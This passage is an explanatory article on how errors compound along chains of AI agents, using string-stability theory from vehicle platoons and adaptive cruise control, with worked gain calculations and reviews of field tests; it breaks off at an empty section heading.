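# Error amplification in chains of AI agents

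## Agents in a chain and the errors they pass on

Error amplification is the growth of a mistake as it passes from one AI agent to the next. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that decides how to turn inputs into outputs or actions without step-by-step human direction. Developers often connect several agents in a chain and give each part of a job, so every agent after the first works from another agent's output. An early mistake can shrink, stay the same, or grow much worse along the chain, depending on how many agents there are and how each handles a wrong input.

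Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents for financial analysis. The first extracts figures from company filings. The second receives only those figures and computes yearly changes and ratios. The third turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviews the report for internal consistency, without access to the filings. In their opening example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent computes an 8.3% rise from the wrong number. The third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain disruption, and the fourth approves the text. Neither number supports the supply-chain explanation, so the third agent has added an unsupported claim to explain the first agent's error.

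Placing the mistake in the first step is realistic. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026), a benchmark for agents that construct financial indicators from company data, analyzes 300 failed runs. The first error was a data error in 87.7% of them (such as a wrong table entry, a missing field or the wrong period) and a calculation error in only 2.6%. Strong models make such errors too. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra through four stages (retrieve, extract, calculate, write) and asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, but the correct number was 2,854,645. The 256 appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group, so a later agent that only checked whether the number was in the source would accept it.

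### Chains, parallel agents and loops

A chain is a series of agents in which each acts on the output of the one before it. If each stage has a different job, as in the Boeing case, the chain is also a pipeline. A link is one agent in a chain together with the message it receives from the previous agent.

Agents in parallel instead receive the same input and answer separately, and a vote or a further agent combines their answers. The other agents can then outvote one agent's mistake, but voting does not correct errors made earlier in the chain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied a chain of three agents that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. The first agent finds the substance's page at the European Chemicals Agency, the second renders the page as images, and the third reads the hazard codes off the images. Three copies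 of the third agent can outvote a single misreading, but if the first agent has found the wrong page, all three copies read the wrong page.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into question-answering systems with six arrangements of agents. An error in the input that the agents shared cut average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in a single agent's input cut it by roughly 2 to 4 points.

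In a loop, an agent's output returns to its own input through other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a feedback cycle as one that can either amplify or dampen a system's behaviour. An error in a chain passes through each agent once, so the chain's length limits how many times the error can grow, whereas in a loop it may return indefinitely. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, a loop can mostly be treated as a longer chain, as Yu and colleagues do by counting every call to an agent as a separate step.

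### Errors with a size

An order can be 10 units too high, or a forecast 3% too low. For errors like these it makes sense to ask whether the next agent's error is bigger or smaller, and the gain of a link is the answer: the size of the error leaving the link divided by the size of the error entering it. With the same gain g at every link, the error develops as

e(k+1) = g · e(k) + w(k)

Here e(k) is the error entering link k, e(k+1) is the error leaving it, and w(k) is whatever new error the link adds. Setting w to zero isolates the fate of one old error. After n links it has gⁿ times its original size, which for an initial error of 1 gives:

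| Gain per link | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

With a gain of 0.8, an order that starts 10 units too high is about 1 unit too high after ten links. With a gain of 1 it is still 10 units too high, and with a gain of 1.2 it is about 62 units too high. A gain of 1.2 looks mild in a test of a single agent, because the output is only a fifth further off than the input, but the error doubles about every four links. Engineers who design lines of automated vehicles want to prevent this growth, so they require string stability, which means that the effect of a disturbance (an unwanted change from outside or at one of the links) must stay within a bound. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) requires the same bound to hold for a line of any length.

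If the agents have different gains, the gains multiply. If one agent with a gain of 5 is followed by nine with a gain of 0.8, the error ends at 0.67 of its original size, but the second agent has acted on an error five times the original. This hardly matters if the agents only write drafts, but if they place orders or move money, the larger error has already done damage by the time later agents reduce it.

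An agent can also have a gain above 1 without making a mistake. Suppose a company's costs rose 5%, from 60 last year to 63 this year, but an extraction agent misreads the 63 as 71. The next agent correctly calculates the rise from 60 to 71 as 18.3%. Its input was 13% too high and its output is 267% too high, so the gain in relative terms is about 21. The relative error grows because subtracting two similar numbers leaves a small difference that still contains the whole error. The input here is in dollars and the output is in percentage points, so a gain means little without a common measure for both, such as relative error.

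For text the choice of measure is harder, and Yu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt at it. They run each task twice, with and without an inserted error. A language model acting as observer then scores how far each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores go from 0 to 1 and cover four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), departures from the source, and irrelevance. To these scores they fit

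output error = M × input error + residual

which is the recursion above with a matrix M in the place of g and the residual in the place of w. The matrix allows one kind of error to come out as another, so that a wrong fact going in can predict an irrelevant answer coming out. A similar matrix describes how messages from earlier agents combine into an agent's input. Multiplying the fitted matrices along the route then predicts the error at the end.

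The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well. On three Qwen models, their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A rival estimate that reduced the whole system to a single number reached only 0.04 to 0.27, which is a reason not to quote one gain for a system that passes text. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the single number. Yu and colleagues also say that the fit does not mean text generation is linear. Scores that stop at 1 cannot keep growing by a fifth at every link, so for agents of this kind the bottom row of the table can hold only while the error is small.

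### Errors that are present or absent

The sentence about supply-chain disruption in the Boeing report is either present or absent, so the next agent cannot pass on 1.2 times as much of it. An error can also change from one kind to the other as it passes between agents. For example, an overstatement of $8.1 billion at the first agent had become a false statement by the third. From that point on there is no quantity to multiply, so calculations have to use probabilities.

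The simplest version supposes that each of n agents fails independently with probability p and that nothing later repairs a failure. All n agents succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chain fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a chain of 20 agents fails about 33% of the time, and a chain of 35 fails more often than it succeeds. To keep the failure rate of a 20-agent chain below 5%, each agent may fail only about once in 390 tasks. The formula has no counterpart to a gain below 1, because for any p above zero, a long enough chain almost certainly fails.

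That result rests on three assumptions: the agents' errors are independent, all agents have the same error probability, and the chain's result is wrong exactly when at least one agent's result is wrong, so no later agent makes up for an earlier one. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sets out these assumptions for agents under attack, but the algebra is the same for ordinary mistakes. The equal probabilities are only a convenience, since one can multiply the agents' individual success rates instead. Maloyan calls the formula "a coarse upper bound" mainly because of the third assumption. If later agents correct even some of the errors they receive, as they sometimes do, the true failure rate falls below the formula's value. Tunctürk and colleagues list three things an agent may do with a mistake it receives: cover it up, pass it on unchanged,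 or turn it into a new mistake.

The independence assumption is harder to assess. If 20 agents each fail on 2% of inputs, the chain fails on 2% of inputs when they all fail on the same ones, and on 40% when no two ever fail on the same input. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 33%, and the per-agent failure rate is not enough to determine which case applies. The formula is too pessimistic when errors tend to occur together, which Maloyan expects to be common because models of the same family share biases. With three or more agents, however, correlations between pairs are not enough to determine whether the formula's estimate is too high or too low, according to the thesis.

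*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result for the steps of a single run. The product of the separate step accuracies equals the reliability of the whole run if the steps are independent, and understates it if each step is more likely to succeed when the earlier steps have succeeded. So if the product of an agent's reported step confidences is far above its actual success rate, positive dependence between the steps cannot explain the gap by itself, and the reported confidences need checking.

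The hazard-code experiment suggests that real failures can be far from independent. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each substance ten times to each of three models. On substances with two or more hazard statements, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in 30 of 70 runs. It failed every time on three of the seven substances and never on the other four, so its average failure rate of 43% describes none of them. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, always on the same substance. The sample is tiny, and the three models did the same task in parallel, so the experiment doesn't show whether the different stages of a chain also fail on the same inputs. If they do, long chains should be more reliable than the formula predicts.

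*Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper from a company that sells checks between agents, makes the opposite objection and calls the calculation "useful only as intuition". It argues that later agents reuse earlier outputs, so an early defect can get worse as well as add to the count. In the company's demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%, and the invoice goes out with correct arithmetic and the wrong price. The objection is fair, but it concerns severity more than frequency. Under the no-repair assumption, a chain fails as soon as it contains one error, so a second error built on the first does not raise the failure rate. The formula does not measure how bad a failure is, so an invoice that is wrong by a cent counts the same as one with four times the permitted discount.

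### Why the question matters for AI safety

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. Hammond and colleagues argue that this can miss the danger, because errors that are acceptable in isolation may compound once agents depend on each other. They also warn that when agents delegate to other agents, instructions and goals may shift a little at each handover, until the result is something the person at the top never asked for. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, which at a steady rate means losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the rate can't be assumed to hold for current agents, but a loss that small is easy to miss in a test of one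 rewrite. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes cascading failures in its category of multi-agent risks, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open problem the conditions under which interactions between agents amplify or dampen errors.

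## How a chain of stable parts can amplify errors

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen gap behind the car ahead by measuring distance and speed and adjusting the throttle and brakes. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, lined up seven identical cars using it behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last car fell below 25 mph, the speed at which its cruise control switches off. The slowdown grew from 6 mph to 25 mph over the seven cars, an average factor of about 1.23 per car.

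Each of these cars has individual stability, meaning that after a disturbance it eventually returns to its normal gap behind a leader driving at a steady speed. But the line lacks string stability, because a disturbance grows as it passes from car to car. A car can brake too hard and then correct itself, but by then the car behind has already reacted to the excess braking. Similarly, an AI agent may revise a bad forecast after the next agent has acted on it.

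In one of the simplest models of car following, both kinds of stability depend on the time gap T and the relaxation time τ. T is the time a car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead, and τ measures how slowly the car adjusts its speed to suit its current gap. According to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a car in this model is individually stable for any positive T and τ, but string stability requires T to be at least 2τ. So a car with a relaxation time of 1 second settles down after a disturbance at any time gap, but a line of such cars amplifies disturbances unless the gaps are at least 2 seconds.

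### What counts as string stable

The definitions differ mainly in where the disturbance enters. An early one, by a researcher named Chu, applied to infinitely long lines of vehicles. Darbha (1997), in *String stability of interconnected systems*, gave a more general one in a dissertation from 1994, and Swaroop and Hedrick (1996), in *String Stability of Interconnected Systems*, brought it into a journal (D. Swaroop is the same author as Darbha). Darbha's definition describes a line that starts slightly out of order and then runs without interference. Let xᵢ(t) be the deviation of vehicle i from its proper state at time t. In the form that *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* uses, the line is string stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every number of vehicles N,

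maxᵢ |xᵢ(0)| < δ  implies  maxᵢ |xᵢ(t)| < ε  for all t ≥ 0

In words, if the deviations start small enough, all later deviations stay as small as one likes. The same δ must work for every number of vehicles N. If δ could depend on N, a line of individually stable cars like the one above would meet the definition, since a longer line could start with smaller deviations. Darbha grants that no real line is infinite, but wants a bound that doesn't depend on length because responses in a long line could otherwise reach the limits of the engines and brakes. Such a bound also lets vehicles join or leave without a new safety analysis.

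This definition doesn't cover a lead car that brakes halfway through the journey. As *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) recounts, a 2014 paper by Ploeg and colleagues put a disturbance at the first vehicle and defined string stability by the response further back. Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability*, give a general version of this input-output definition. For a line where influence runs only from front to back, it reads

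‖yᵢ‖ ≤ a(‖u‖) + Qₙ(x(0))  for every vehicle i in a line of any length n

Here u is the disturbance at the front and yᵢ is the response of vehicle i. The function a must be the same for all line lengths. The term Qₙ accounts for starting deviations and may depend on the length. The double bars denote a norm, a single number that measures the size of a whole signal over time. In the simplest case a(‖u‖) is γ‖u‖ with γ at most 1, so no vehicle's response is larger than the original disturbance. Karafyllis and colleagues show that for a one-way line it is enough to check a single vehicle. If that vehicle's response is never larger than its input, apart from a term for its own starting deviation, lines of every length are string stable.

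Whether a chain counts as amplifying errors can depend on the norm used to measure the signal. One common norm is the largest value the signal ever reaches, and another is its energy (the square root of the summed squares). *Network Systems and String Stability* (Stüdli, Seron and Middleton, 2017) reproduces an example in which the peaks get higher as the line gets longer but also die away faster, so the energy stays bounded and the largest value doesn't. If the harm comes from one extreme moment, such as a collision or a huge wrong order, the largest value is the relevant measure. The result can also depend on where the disturbance enters and where the response is measured. In another example from the paper, each vehicle reacts to both of its neighbours. A knock to the first vehicle never produces a growing response in the last, but a knock to the last vehicle produces a response in the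 first that grows with the length of the line.

Disturbance string stability, from the 2017 paper on delay-based spacing, allows a new disturbance wᵢ at every vehicle. It requires

maxᵢ |xᵢ(t)| ≤ β(maxᵢ |xᵢ(0)|, t) + σ(maxᵢ ‖wᵢ‖)

for every N, at least as long as the starting deviations and the disturbances stay below fixed limits. The term β fades to zero as time passes, and σ depends only on the largest disturbance at any one vehicle. This is the closest of the three definitions to a chain of AI agents, where each agent can add an error of its own.

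The condition on each vehicle is slightly stricter here. The paper proves disturbance string stability if the gain from one vehicle to the next is strictly below 1, whereas a gain of exactly 1 is good enough when the only disturbance comes from the front. With a gain of g and a new error of at most w at every link, the total error can reach

w + gw + g²w + … = w / (1 − g)

The bound on the accumulated error is five times the error of a single link for g = 0.8 and a hundred times for g = 0.99. At g = 1 errors don't fade, so 50 links that each add an error of w in the same direction end with an error of 50w, and no single bound holds for chains of every length.

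### The gain between neighbours

Braking and accelerating produce signals that change over time, and a car may amplify slow changes while it damps fast ones. Engineers therefore calculate a separate gain for each frequency. Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls in a regular wave with frequency ω. A follower with a linear controller ends up in a wave of the same frequency, with a different height and some delay. The transfer function Γ gives both, and its magnitude |Γ(jω)| is the follower's wave height divided by the leader's. Any disturbance is a sum of such waves, and n identical cars multiply each wave by |Γ(jω)|ⁿ. To prevent growth at every frequency, the peak of the transfer function must not exceed 1:

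|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1  for every ω

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, work this out for a common model of cruise control:

acceleration = k₁ · (gap − η − T · own speed) + k₂ · (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The constant η is the distance the car keeps at a standstill. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The transfer function from one car's speed to the next is then

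Γ(z) = (k₂z + k₁) / (z² + (k₁T + k₂)z + k₁)  with z = jω and j = √−1

Individual stability depends only on the denominator, and any positive values of k₁, k₂ and T are enough for it. String stability depends on the whole fraction. Squaring the magnitudes and cancelling common terms turns the peak condition into

k₂² ≤ ω² − 2k₁ + (k₁T + k₂)²

The right-hand side is smallest for very slow waves, where ω² is close to zero, so those decide the matter. What remains is

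k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

In one simulation, nine cars with k₁ = k₂ = 0.5 follow a leader that suddenly slows down. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the left-hand side is only 1.03, and the cars overshoot. With a gap of 3.2 seconds, it is 8.3, and each car responds more smoothly than the one ahead of it. The boundary between these two behaviors is 1.24 seconds for these settings.

The peak gain at 0.75 seconds is 1.11, for a wave that repeats about every 13 seconds. This compounds to a factor of 2.6 over nine cars. Waves that repeat faster than about every 9 seconds shrink, so a test that only used quick taps on the brakes could miss the problem. "String unstable" means that some disturbances grow, though others may die out. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues also found this for a real car, a 2015 electric luxury model. The models they fitted to its behaviour were string unstable at both the shortest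 and the longest gap setting, yet simulated lines of moderate length damped some disturbances.

At ω = 0 the gain is always 1, because if the leader slows to 44 mph permanently, every follower must eventually slow to 44 mph too. A designer therefore can't require damping at every frequency.

Darbha objects that earlier engineers treated the peak condition as the definition. In his account it is necessary but not sufficient, because it limits the energy of the response, and a response with less energy than its input can still have a larger maximum value. The two measures agree if the response to a brief disturbance never changes sign, for example if a car slows down and recovers without exceeding its original speed.

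### Why eigenvalues miss the growth

The usual stability test for a linear system uses eigenvalues. Suppose the errors of all agents evolve as e(t+1) = A·e(t), where A is a matrix. Each eigenvalue of A is the factor by which a particular pattern of error, its eigenvector, is multiplied at every step. If all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, every error eventually dies out. A one-way chain of any length can pass this test and still amplify errors enormously.

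Suppose that each agent in a chain keeps a running forecast and updates it every round, using its own previous forecast and the one it receives from the agent before it. The error of agent k develops as

eₖ(t+1) = 0.5·eₖ(t) + 0.6·eₖ₋₁(t)

If an agent receives correct forecasts, its own error halves every round, so it is individually stable. For three agents the matrix is

| | from agent 1 | from agent 2 | from agent 3 |
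|---|---|---|---|
| to agent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| to agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| to agent 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The entries above the diagonal are zero because no agent receives anything from the agents behind it. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so they are all 0.5, however long the chain is.

Now suppose the forecast at the front is wrong by 1 in every round. The first agent's error settles where e₁ = 0.5·e₁ + 0.6, which gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The second agent receives this lasting error of 1.2, and its own error settles at 1.44. Agent k's error settles at 1.2ᵏ, which is about 38 for the twentieth agent. In the previous section's terms, the transfer function between neighbours is 0.6/(z − 0.5), where z now lies on the unit circle because time moves in rounds. Its peak magnitude is 1.2, which occurs, as before, for the slowest disturbances.

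If a tester gives one agent a wrong input and checks only its next output, the tester measures a gain of 0.6 and concludes that the agent damps errors. The gain of 1.2 appears only if the wrong input persists, because the agent then adds each round's error to the error it still carries from earlier rounds.

An error that lasts for a single round is even more misleading:

| Agent | Settled error if the front is wrong by 1 in every round | Largest error if the front is wrong by 1 in one round |
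|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 38 | 2.5 |

The brief error seems to die out over the first few agents, but it passes its original size at the fifteenth and reaches 2.5 at the twentieth. Its peak falls as it spreads over more rounds, while its sum over all rounds rises by a fifth at every agent. In a long chain, this growth outweighs the effect of the spreading. The largest error at agent 20 arrives about 38 rounds after the mistake at the front. A trial with five agents, or one that stopped after 20 rounds, would miss it.

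The eigenvalue of 0.5 is correct, but it describes very little because the matrix has only one eigenvector, the pattern in which only the last agent has an error. That error halves every round, since no agent follows the last one. Every other pattern of error feeds into agents further down the chain.

A matrix is normal if it has enough perpendicular eigenvectors to build any pattern. If its eigenvalues are also below 1, the total size of an error can only fall. The matrix of a one-way chain is non-normal, so errors can grow for a long time before they decay, and the eigenvalues describe only the final decay. In a longer chain, errors peak higher and later.

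The example also fails Darbha's definition, which involves no disturbance after the start. Suppose the front is correct and every agent starts with an error of 1. After one round, all agents except the first have an error of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and their errors keep growing by 10% per round until the correct information from the front reaches them. Agent 20's error reaches 6.1 after 19 rounds. However small the starting errors are, they exceed any given limit in a long enough chain.

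Changing the 0.6 to 0.4 leaves every eigenvalue at 0.5, but each agent's lasting error now settles at 0.8 times the previous agent's, which makes it about 0.01 at the twentieth agent instead of 38. The eigenvalues therefore don't show whether errors shrink or grow along the chain. Karafyllis and colleagues treat the same system in continuous time, where the rate of change of xᵢ is a·xᵢ₋₁ − k·xᵢ, and prove string stability when |a| ≤ k. So each part has to correct itself at least as strongly as its neighbour disturbs it. In the forecasting chain, an agent removes 0.5 of its own error per round, so errors don't grow along the chain if each agent takes on at most 0.5 of its neighbour's.

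Stüdli and colleagues show the effect in simulated lines of 5 to 100 vehicles. The line is stable at every length, but the longer it is, the more the last vehicle responds to a disturbance to the first. In this example, an error in a single isolated vehicle decays without oscillating, and the peak gain between neighbours works out at about 1.09. Stüdli and colleagues distinguish this effect from eventual instability, where a line beyond a certain length no longer settles.

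Eigenvalues do detect the growth if the chain closes into a ring. If agent 1 receives the last agent's forecast, an error of 1 in every agent becomes 1.1 in the next round, and 1.1 is now an eigenvalue of the matrix. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues used the same approach when they calculated whether identical cars on a circular road would settle, because a controller that fails there can't be string stable on a straight road either. Eigenvalues are informative for the same reason in networks that actually contain loops.

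### Tests of cruise control on real cars

The eight-car test used only one car model. To test more, Gunter and colleagues drove over 1,200 miles, mostly with a lead car following set speed patterns and a test car following it under cruise control. They tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Because the control software is secret, they fitted the cruise-control model described above, with an added sensor delay, to the speeds recorded at each car's shortest and longest gap settings. All fourteen fitted models were string unstable.

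The fitted values also show how far the cars are from string stability. Ignoring the delay, string stability requires k₁T² + 2k₂T to be at least 2, and the fourteen fits give values between 0.30 and 0.90. The delay makes the condition harder to meet. On every car, the longest gap setting comes closer to 2 than the shortest. In the model from the eight-car test, the longest setting raises the time gap T from 0.82 to 2.05 seconds, but the fitted reaction to speed differences, k₂, halves from 0.34 to 0.17. The more sluggish controller cancels most of the benefit of the longer gap, so the total rises only from 0.59 to 0.74.

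Judging a line of cars from a model of one car is indirect, and some fits were poor. For a hybrid hatchback, which brakes well but accelerates slowly, the error in the predicted gap reached 9.5 metres when the lead car made sudden dips in speed. In the eight-car test, the only direct comparison, the model underestimated the slowdown, predicting that the last car would slow to about 33 mph when the real one fell below 25 mph. The cars also differed a lot in how fast disturbances grew. In simulations of the same 6 mph slowdown, one SUV at its shortest setting failed in any line of more than four vehicles, while the hybrid managed lines of up to 15. Every car model failed once the line was long enough.

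Tests by other groups agree with the main finding. Korbmacher and colleagues review several of them, including one in Sweden with five cars from four manufacturers and one in Hungary with ten cars, and both found string instability. The Swedish cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. On public roads, another team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. (The review gives the final disturbance in the eight-car test as 19 mph, but that is the amount added to the original 6.)

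The review concludes that string stability depends heavily on the time gap and the response time, and that manufacturers accept slow responses to keep the ride smooth. A database of several road experiments also shows unstable behaviour at short gap settings and more stability at long ones. This fits the seven-car study if "more stable" means slower growth, since even the longest settings in that study did not stop the growth.

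It is less clear whether cruise control is worse than human driving, because humans also amplify disturbances. In a Japanese experiment, 22 drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam with no obstacle. Gunter and colleagues leave open whether commercial systems do better than people, but according to the review they often do worse. One good link can help a lot. In a later ring experiment with 21 vehicles, traffic flowed noticeably more smoothly when a single car switched to a controller with a large time gap.

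Large gaps have a cost, because fewer cars fit on the road. Fixed distances would pack cars more tightly, but a linear controller that sees only the car ahead then has to amplify some disturbances. Cooperative cruise control, in which cars also send each other data by radio, gets by with much shorter time gaps. Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, use a formula for the smallest time gap at which suitable controller settings can guarantee string stability:

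smallest gap = 2(τ + Δ) / (2r·kₐ + 1)

In this formula, τ is the engine lag, Δ is the radio message delay, r is the number of cars ahead that send data, and kₐ is the weight the controller gives to their acceleration. With an engine lag of 0.3 seconds, a message delay of 0.1 seconds, one car sending data and a weight of 0.5, the smallest gap is 0.4 seconds. A longer message delay directly increases this gap.

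Recent results are in the same range. In simulations for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4. The shortest string-stable gap confirmed with real vehicles is 0.25 seconds, according to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026). Gaps in the international standard for ordinary cruise control range from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. The most direct comparison in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues is a 2014 test of four cars that carried both systems. The line amplified disturbances with ordinary cruise control but was string stable with the cooperative version.

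## Why following only the neighbour ahead amplifies errors

The cruise-control model of the previous section is string stable if k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2, where T is the time gap. Keeping a fixed distance requires T = 0, which turns the condition into 0 ≥ 2. No settings can meet it, and every wave slower than √(2k₁) radians per second grows from car to car. Reacting more strongly to speed differences, by raising k₂, only slows the growth. With k₁ = 1, the peak gain is 1.15 for k₂ = 2 and 1.009 for k₂ = 10. Over 20 cars, these gains compound to factors of 18 and 1.2 respectively, so the growth may be tolerable in a short line if the cars' engines and sensors can handle the larger k₂.

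*Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) proved that every linear controller amplifies some disturbances if it keeps a fixed distance from the vehicle ahead and measures only that distance.

### The argument step by step

Let xᵢ be the position of vehicle i, measured from where it should be, so that the fixed distance drops out. The letter s takes the place of z in the previous section, and multiplying a signal by s gives its rate of change. The controller's command uᵢ sets the acceleration, so

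s²xᵢ = uᵢ

The command depends only on the distance to the vehicle ahead. K stands for any linear rule the designer likes, including one that uses the rate at which the distance changes:

uᵢ = K · (xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

xᵢ = T · xᵢ₋₁  with T = K / (s² + K)

From here on, T is the transfer function of a link and h is the time gap. The same T turns an error in one gap into an error in the next.

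Bode's complementary sensitivity integral, a standard result in control theory, limits what T can look like in a stable system of this kind:

∫ ln|T(jω)| / ω² dω = π · Σ 1/q ≥ 0  (over all frequencies ω from 0 to ∞)

The sum runs over the zeros q of K/s² that have a positive real part, and is zero if there are none. The logarithm is positive at frequencies that the link amplifies and negative at frequencies that it damps. No vehicle can follow very fast waves, so |T| approaches zero at high frequencies and the logarithm there is negative. Since the total can't be negative, |T| must exceed 1 at some other frequency. A designer can choose which frequencies are amplified and how widely to spread the amplification, but can't eliminate it.

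An example also shows the problem without using frequencies. Suppose the lead car speeds up from 20 to 21 metres per second. The follower responds a little late and falls 2 metres behind its proper place. To make up the 2 metres, it has to drive faster than 21 metres per second for a while. The third car then has to follow a bigger change of speed and make up the distance it has lost itself.

Seiler and colleagues' example is a line of six cars, 5 metres apart, whose leader accelerates from rest to 20 metres per second in 12 seconds. The gain peaks at 1.21 for a wave that repeats about every 7 seconds. The cars furthest from the leader have the largest gap errors.

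The proof rests on these assumptions:

- All vehicles have the same dynamics, which are linear, with one command going in and one position coming out.
- The dynamics contain two integrators: acceleration adds up to speed, and speed adds up to position. The response to very fast commands fades to zero.
- All vehicles use the same linear controller, which makes each of them individually stable and doesn't cancel an integrator.
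- The controller's only measurement is the distance to the vehicle ahead.
- The target distance is constant.

Seiler and colleagues acknowledge that real cars do not fully meet the first two assumptions, because dynamics differ between cars and include effects such as wind drag.

### Which assumptions matter

Later results show that error growth depends less on the linear controller and the single measurement than one might expect. *String Instabilities in Formation Flight* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) extends the proof to vehicles with many inputs and outputs, such as aeroplanes and helicopters. *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control* (Middleton and Braslavsky, 2010) covers controllers that differ from vehicle to vehicle and exchange data with a limited number of neighbours in both directions. Disturbances still grow, even with a small time gap, as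 long as the controllers' high-frequency response and settling time stay within fixed limits.

*Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) gives the broadest result, covering nonlinear controllers that have memory, can change over time and can exchange perfect messages with nearby vehicles. The proof constructs a disturbance that no such controller can handle. The push on each vehicle increases evenly from zero at the leader to full strength at the last vehicle, so every gap is off by the same amount. Vehicles in the middle of the line all measure the same thing and have the same controller, so they react in the same way. Equal reactions don't change the distances between them, so the gap errors keep growing until information arrives from an end of the line, where the situation is different.

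Information takes longer to travel through a longer line. When vehicles look one vehicle ahead and update ten times a second, a push of at most 1 metre per second squared leaves half the gaps in a line of 100 wrong by 0.13 metres after 5 seconds. In a line of 1,000, half are wrong by 1.25 metres after 50 seconds. The proof still requires identical controllers, second-order dynamics, measurements relative to neighbours, and a time step that doesn't shrink as the line grows. Farnam and Sarlette also concede that such a carefully arranged push may become less likely as the line grows, so the worst case may be too strict a standard.

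The assumption of two integrators is necessary. *String stability of energy-saving aircraft formations* (Riehl, Hufstedler and colleagues, 2021) simulates airliners that save fuel by flying in the rising air of each other's wakes. Its aircraft model has only one integrator in each direction, because rudders and ailerons respond quickly compared with the movement of the whole aircraft. The general form of the Bode integral has another term on the right-hand side, −π/(2Kᵥ), where 1/Kᵥ is how far a follower ends up lagging behind a leader that moves at a constant speed of 1. This lag is zero with two integrators, so the term vanishes, but with one integrator the total can be negative, so a link can damp waves at every frequency. In the paper, a standard controller did this while keeping a fixed distance between aircraft.

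However, the wakes pushed the simulated aircraft out of position, and the aircraft stayed there. Riehl and colleagues then added integral control, which sums the remaining error over time and keeps correcting until it is gone. This removed the offset but introduced a second integrator, and the aircraft began to amplify disturbances. So the amplification comes from requiring a follower to settle at exactly the right distance whatever the leader's constant speed. The remedies either relax this requirement or give the follower more information.

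### A gap that grows with speed

If the follower keeps a time gap, or time headway, of 2 seconds, its correct distance is 2 metres longer at 21 metres per second than at 20. The follower in the example can therefore stay the 2 metres further back that it fell, and it never has to drive faster than the leader. With a headway of h, the Bode integral can fall to −πh/2.

The headway has to be long enough. Klinge and Middleton (2009), in *Time Headway Requirements for String Stability of Homogeneous Linear Unidirectionally Connected Systems*, derived the threshold:

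h₀ = the largest value, over all ω, of √( (|T(jω)|² − 1) / ω² )

Here T is the transfer function at a fixed distance. Below h₀, the effect of disturbances grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Above it, the effect stays within a bound that doesn't depend on the number. At exactly h₀, it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number. For K = s + 1 the threshold is 1.47 seconds, and for K = 2s + 1 it is √2, or 1.41 seconds. (The paper gives these two values the wrong way round.)

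Vehicles may need a longer headway if they have to estimate the gap. For robots with limited communication, *Safety-Critical Formation Control of Non-Holonomic Multi-Robot Systems in Communication-Limited Environments* (2024) finds that one family of settings requires a headway of at least 3 divided by the estimator's gain, so a slower estimator, which has a lower gain, requires a longer headway.

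### An absolute reference

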